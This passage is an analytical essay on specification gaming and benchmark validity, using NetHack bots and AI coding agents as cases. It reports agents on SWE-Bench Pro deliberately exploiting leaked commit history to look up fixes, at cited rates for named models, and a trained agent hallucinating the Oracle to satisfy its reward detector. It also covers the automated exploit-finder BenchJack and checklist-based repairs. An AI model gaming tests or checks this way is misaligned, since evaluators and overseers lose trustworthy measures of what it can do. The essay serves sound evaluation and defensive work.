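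Opus 4.6 lost nearly 7 points in Gupta and colleagues' test and less than 1 in Jain's, even though Jain closed more routes. The tests used different harnesses and instructions, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, telling a model to keep working without stopping made it look for the answer more often. A fall in score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

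A model's score can also fall because the model stops cheating, even if the benchmark doesn't change. Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI used language models to look for deliberate exploitation in successful runs (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). On SWE-Bench Pro, they found it in 73% of the tasks compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had exploited the benchmark on 12 of those 13. The test conditions were not identical, so the figures are a rough guide.

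In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models with the leak closed and the internet blocked, and found that nearly all of them still tried to look up the fix.

To check a repair, Luo and colleagues first replay the recorded exploit and then let agents attempt the task from scratch. Replay alone is not enough because, in their case studies, a patch could block the exact commands an agent had used while leaving the same answer available elsewhere. After their final patches, no agent they tested reached the answers.

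Removing the history does not fix weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from a repaired second version of SWE-Bench Pro and found that a wrong solution could pass on 23 of them. One such solution was just a table of the tests' 16 inputs and the right output for each. Scores measured after later commits were removed may therefore still be too high.

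Some evaluators have changed how they use SWE-bench Verified or dropped it. In its own runs, the research group Epoch AI deletes all commit history after the date of the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because scores increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Deleting commits cannot fix that problem, because the model has already learned the answers.

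### How much of each result was left

Go-Explore comes first, followed by the software agents, the GPU code and the Brute.

| Result | Fix | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore's trained players | Sticky actions and random waits during the test | All of the reported score |
| Agents on SWE-Bench Pro | Removal of later commits | 97–101% of the score for most models, 75% for the worst affected |
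| Sakana AI's revised system | Exclusion of flawed tasks | 23% of the average gain in speed |
| The Brute | Sticky actions during training | 0–38% of the score, depending on the game |

Go-Explore is the least comparable case, because its developers had closed the exploit before they measured the final scores. The GPU figure depends on the measure used. Comparing the speed-ups themselves, instead of the gains over PyTorch, gives 1.49 / 3.13, so 48% of the speed-up remained. That is still less than the worst affected software agent kept and more than the Brute kept in any game, so the order doesn't change.

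## What the cases share, where they differ and what they say about benchmarks

The NetHack exploits differ mainly in where the flaw lay and who chose to use it.

| Case | Where the flaw lay | Who chose the exploit | What the fix changed | Ability without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed attacks on NAO, 2009 | Program | Players | The seed became unpredictable and changed during play | Ordinary human play |
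| BotHack's pudding farm, 2015 | Rules | Programmer | Killing divided puddings stopped paying | Often reached the castle, once got deep into Gehennom |
| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | Program | Programmers | A new random number generator | Probably very little |
| Cautious entries in the 2021 contest | Measure | Programmers | A later benchmark, BALROG, dropped points | Survival near the top of the dungeon |
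| Motif's Oracle agent, 2023 | Measure | Trained agent | Hallucinated Oracles stopped counting | Newly trained agents still found the real Oracle, less often |
| Item duplication on NAO, 2026 | Program | Person with an AI model | The crash stopped working | Kraken farming, using wishes already gained |

Each flaw came from a wrong assumption. A dice roll is fair only if nobody knows the next number, and the Oracle task works only if whatever looks like the Oracle is the Oracle. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article on failures of this kind, that designers rarely make such assumptions on purpose, and that usually the detail never occurred to them.

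### Whether a hand-written exploit is specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

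The argument for calling BotHack's farm specification gaming is that its win doesn't show what people thought a win would show. The NetHack Wiki describes the 2015 win as the arrival of a "true bot", one with an internal model of the game that could make reasoned decisions. A farm supplies so much equipment that the bot no longer has to make some of those decisions.

Two of the three common replies to calling the farm specification gaming are weak. Krakovna and colleagues count a student who knowingly copies another student's homework as an example, so the programmers' knowing what they were doing doesn't rule it out. Specification gaming by definition meets the literal specification, so the reply that the rules allowed farming shows only that the farm could qualify.

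The better reply is that human experts farmed too. If a person's win counted in full after killing a thousand puddings, then a win never showed that a player could succeed without farming, and BotHack met the same standard as everyone else. Players disagreed about that standard. According to the NetHack Wiki, knowing in advance how to get past every problem goes against the spirit of the game, though using that knowledge still takes skill.

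The answer therefore depends on whose objective it was. krajj7 wanted a bot that could win without debug mode and got one, so BotHack was not gaming krajj7's specification. If a researcher later cites the win as proof of general skill, the fault is in the researcher's inference, because the researcher never gave BotHack a task.

SWAGGINZZZ also did what its programmers wanted. Whether it gamed NAO's speed rankings is less clear, because the administrators never defined what the rankings were meant to reward. The team expected the dispute and wrote that "some will argue" the bot cheated. The NLE rules of Küttler and colleagues ban random-number manipulation, so in a test under those rules the bot would have broken them, which is easier to judge than whether it gamed them.

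The 2021 entries that hid on the first level to protect their median score are a clear case of specification gaming by people. Motif's agent is an equally clear case, but nobody planned its exploit. The duplication bug is not specification gaming, because the model did what its user asked.

So a hand-written exploit can be specification gaming, but judged by what their programmers wanted, the two famous bot wins were not. BotHack's hand-written farm is evidence about krajj7 and NetHack 3.4.3. The learned hallucination trick is also evidence about the training method, because it shows that training can find a flaw that nobody pointed out.

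Benchmark designers have started to sort such behaviour into kinds. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks for AI agents, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent carries it out and the purpose is clear from the commands themselves. An attempt still counts if it is blocked or the agent later undoes it. Reviewers can use the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never require it, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. They record ambiguous specification gaming separately.

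The benchmark gives trying out a generator's private seeds as one example of an exploit attempt, which is close to what SWAGGINZZZ's team did with its table of 4.3 billion seeds. It allows agents to reuse public methods, so pudding farming, which players had explained in public guides for years, would probably count as allowed or ambiguous. The NetHack community likewise considers farming dubious and seed manipulation cheating.

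### Testing whether the fixes made the difference

Researchers often attribute the early bots' success to their exploits. In *LuckyMera*, a paper on a framework for building NetHack agents, Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues (2023) write that BotHack succeeded "mostly using an exploit" that no longer works. Hambro and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the early bots "often made progress" through bugs and weaknesses that the developers have since removed.

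Testing the stronger claim would require running the same bot in both the old game and the new one, with its farming code on and off in each.

| | Farming code on | Farming code off |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack 3.4.3 | **A.** First win in January 2015, from an unknown number of games | **B.** By December 2014, often reached the castle and once got deep into Gehennom, with no recorded win |
| NetHack 3.6.0 or later | **C.** No recorded games | **D.** No recorded games |

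Even the top row is incomplete. krajj7 gives no win rates, the bots in cells A and B differed in other ways besides the farm, and the two wins of June 2015 could belong in either cell.

All four cells matter. If each letter stands for the bot's win rate in that cell, the total fall from the old game to the new one is

A − C = (A − B) + (B − D) + (D − C).

A − B measures how much the farm helped in the old game. B − D measures how much the other changes in the new version hurt a bot that never farmed. D − C measures how much running a useless farm hurts, since a bot that kept splitting puddings for items that never came would waste food and take needless risks.

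Suppose, with invented numbers, that BotHack won 10% of its games in A and 0.5% in C. If it won 2% in B and 1% in D, the farm accounts for 8 of the 9.5 points lost, and Quarantiello and colleagues are right. If it won 9% in B and 1% in D, the farm accounts for only one point and the other changes for eight. Someone who saw only A and C could not tell which of these had happened.

The experiment would be practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 5% and 1%, a tester needs about 280 games per cell, or 1,120 in all. BotHack's complete run in debug mode took an hour and 42 minutes. At that rate, the experiment would take about 80 days on one computer, or five days on 16. Games with a farm would take longer, but many others would end early because the character died.

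A small number of games would not be enough to measure BotHack's win rate without the farm. Even if it had lost 50 games in a row, its true win rate could still have been as high as 6%.

### Other changes between the versions

The weaker Elbereth engraving is the most obvious complication in comparing BotHack across NetHack versions. The engraving no longer provides a safe place to fight. According to NetHackWiki's *Elbereth*, it also used to work in Gehennom and on the final levels, but has had no effect there since 3.6.0. BotHack's best game without a farm ended in Gehennom, so the new rule would have removed a protection where the bot still needed help.

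Players of the old version could also write the word several times in one engraving, so that one copy would survive if another got smudged. Since 3.6.0 the word must be the only text on its square, so a bot that wrote extra copies would get no protection. The log does not record whether BotHack did this.

NetHack 3.6.0 also made many smaller changes. When announcing it, the NetHack DevTeam wrote that its changes to play drew on more than ten years of accumulated patches, some from variants such as UnNetHack and NetHack 4. Comparing 3.4.3 with 3.6.0 is therefore a poor test of the effect of pudding farming, because the developers changed so much else at once.

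A cleaner test would compare two copies of NetHack 3.6.0, one unchanged and one altered only to restore the old rewards for killing divided puddings. NetHack's code is open, so a programmer could make this change, much as Klissarov and colleagues built a second version of the Oracle task.

Comparisons of champions across versions are also biased. TASVideos reports that the developers fixed some tricks in 3.4.3 specifically because they had seen speedrunners use them. If developers target the techniques of the most successful players, those players' performance will tend to drop more than others' in the new version, even if the game is no harder in general.

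The exploit almost certainly explains SWAGGINZZZ's success. Without knowing the random numbers, the bot could not have rehearsed, and few of its dangerous steps were likely to succeed the first time.

Whether BotHack owed its success mostly to farming depends on how success is measured. All its recorded wins came after krajj7 added farming, but the bot had already made so much of its progress through the dungeon that the exploit can't explain most of what it could do.

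### Reporting a result so that others can use it

A result should be reported with the exact version of the game, though the version number is sometimes not enough. Before 3.6.0, whoever compiled NetHack could leave out Elbereth, so two servers running 3.4.3 could offer different games. NAO had its own fixes too. The 2021 contest also depended on the version of the research interface, NLE. Hambro and colleagues opened the contest with NLE 0.7.0, fixed small bugs during the first month, then froze the software at 0.7.3 and ran every evaluation on that version.

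Simple facts about a result can get lost. krajj7 links the record of BotHack's first win to the server nethack.xd.cm, while the NetHack Wiki lists the server as acehack.de. Both addresses may belong to one machine, but a reader who wants to know exactly which game the bot beat has to check whether they do.

Human baselines also depend on the version of the game. BALROG measures the progress of models that play NetHack 3.6.6, but its estimates are based partly on human games from before 3.6.0, when players could still farm puddings for items and rely on the stronger Elbereth. The effect on the median human game is probably tiny, since most of those games ended long before a farm was possible. It could be larger for the few players who got deep into the dungeon.

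Wins on different versions shouldn't go into one ranking. The Atari experiments suggest that no single conversion factor, such as counting a win on 3.4.3 as half a win on 3.6.6, would work, because the same repair ruined one method's performance and barely affected two others. Running several old bots on both versions would at least show which kinds of program a change affects.

The designers should also list forbidden methods in advance. The NLE rules do this, but someone has to check that entrants obey them. For *OWE-Bench*, language models read every trial, and people then compared each finding with the agent's commands, the instructions and the grading code. Eleven cases were still borderline. The benchmark's developers left them out of the count but published them, so readers who would classify them differently can adjust the total.

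Finally, a report of a win should include the number of losses, which neither BotHack's log nor SWAGGINZZZ's write-up gives. Without the number of attempts, a single win is very weak evidence of how often the program would win again.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar difficulty, because they cannot measure a trait such as anxiety directly, the way they can measure height. They call the trait they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about it.

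Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to tests of language models in *Measuring what Matters*. From 46,114 conference papers, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed them. For each benchmark, the reviewers looked at what ability it was meant to measure, what task represented that ability, how the task was scored, and what the developers concluded from the scores.

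About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference.

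One of their eight recommendations is that anyone who revises a benchmark should document the differences and report scores on both the old and new versions. For NetHack, that would mean filling in the empty row of BotHack's table.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, deal with tests in which an AI agent has to carry out a task over many steps. They separate two requirements:

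- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability in question.
- **Outcome validity:** the checking procedure reports success if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.

The NetHack cases can be usefully divided into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ did carry the Amulet out and offer it, so the outcome was valid. If the win was supposed to show skilled play under uncertainty, task validity failed for SWAGGINZZZ, because it had removed the uncertainty. Outcome validity failed for Motif's agent, because the program reported that the hero had found the Oracle when the hero was several levels above her.

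The two failures need different fixes. A better check would have caught the hallucination, but no check of whether the hero ascended would have caught SWAGGINZZZ.

Zhu and colleagues turned their requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

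Several items on the checklist would have applied to NetHack. Designers should freeze the environment when they release the benchmark, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and clear away anything left by earlier runs. NAO's list of past players was left over from earlier games and changed the random numbers in a later player's game. The checklist also recommends looking closely at odd results in trial runs. If agents succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

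Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, used the same checklist. Its developers closed shortcuts that trial runs had exposed. A separate program now computes the score on data that the agent never sees, and an AI auditor reads every run for signs of gaming. The developers checked the auditor against human judgement. They say the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

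### Comparing several measures

Another way to detect a misleading score is to compare it with other measures of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic signs of a sound test. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

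The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which each score reflects a hidden ability plus an error:

score on a test = weight of the ability in that test × ability + error.

An exploit in one test raises the score on that test alone, so that score stands out from the rest. For example, the item-duplication game on NAO ended with 29.9 million points, more than four times the average for winning human games, but Thacker does not claim a win. Comparing points with victories would show that the score needed an explanation. The 2021 entries that gathered points on the first level would have stood out in the same way if the organisers had also ranked them by depth.

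Comparing measures within NetHack fails to reveal an exploit that improves all of them together. SWAGGINZZZ reached the bottom of the dungeon, came back up and won, so it did very well on depth, victory and speed. The comparison works best for finding flaws in the scoring. To expose a flaw in the rules or the program, a tester has to change the game itself, for instance by running the bot on a copy with fresh random numbers.

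### Where the pressure goes after a fix

Fixing one flaw makes the next most convenient one more attractive. After NAO's developers stopped the duplication bug, Thacker turned to krakens and still took first place. When players of the variant SLASH'EM could no longer farm puddings for items, they discussed farming gremlins instead. Benchmark designers should plan for several rounds of repair.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) tries to automate those rounds. Its system, BenchJack, uses coding agents to search benchmarks for exploits. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and on most of the ten its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

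An extended version of BenchJack alternates between finding flaws and patching them. On four benchmarks, this cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, it fully patched two of the four, WebArena, which uses realistic websites, and OSWorld, which uses desktop software. "Fully" presumably means that BenchJack could find no more flaws, though a stronger agent might. None of the four had fatal design flaws, and patches may not be enough for benchmarks that do.

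Krakovna and colleagues expect small faults in a specification to matter more as learning algorithms improve, and this happened with the Oracle task. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on which model is being tested, and an audit from two years ago is weak evidence that it is valid for this year's models.

### Exploit-finding as an ability

One could object that exploits deserve credit. Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming "a good sign" for research on learning algorithms, which aims to build agents that achieve whatever objective they receive. If an agent finds an unexpected way to do that, the algorithm is working.

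Krakovna and colleagues compare exploits with Move 37, as do Dharna and colleagues. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game, and experts now study it. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process of optimisation produces both such discoveries and exploits. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on one spectrum and concede that nobody has an objective way to tell them apart.

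Finding flaws is also useful work. Before releasing 3.6.0, the DevTeam built an automated tester that fed the game unusual input to provoke crashes. The company Antithesis used NetHack to demonstrate a product that searches for faults. Both would value a model that can find an exploitable crash in a few hours.

The objection is correct that finding exploits is a real ability, but that does little to defend the early bots' results. People discovered the pudding farming that BotHack used and worked out how SWAGGINZZZ could find the seed. If these wins show a talent for finding exploits, it is those people's talent. Only Motif's agent and Thacker's model found anything themselves.

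Exploit-finding also needs its own test. When a single score rewards both playing well and breaking the game, a buyer or researcher can't tell which of the two a program is good at. Subtracting a program's score on the repaired benchmark from its score on the faulty one doesn't measure exploit-finding accurately either, because the program may use an exploit on a task it could have solved without one. In a proper test, researchers would ask the program to find flaws, then count the new ones and check that each works.

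Move 37 is still a fair warning against banning strategies just because they look strange. But AlphaGo's designers could readily accept the move because they wanted the program to win, and the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win. NetHack players who specialise in assisted runs have similarly clear rules. TASVideos lists its tricks for a specific version, 3.4.3, and has a class of runs that may not corrupt the game's memory. Within that limit, players can be as devious as they like, and viewers know which methods were allowed.
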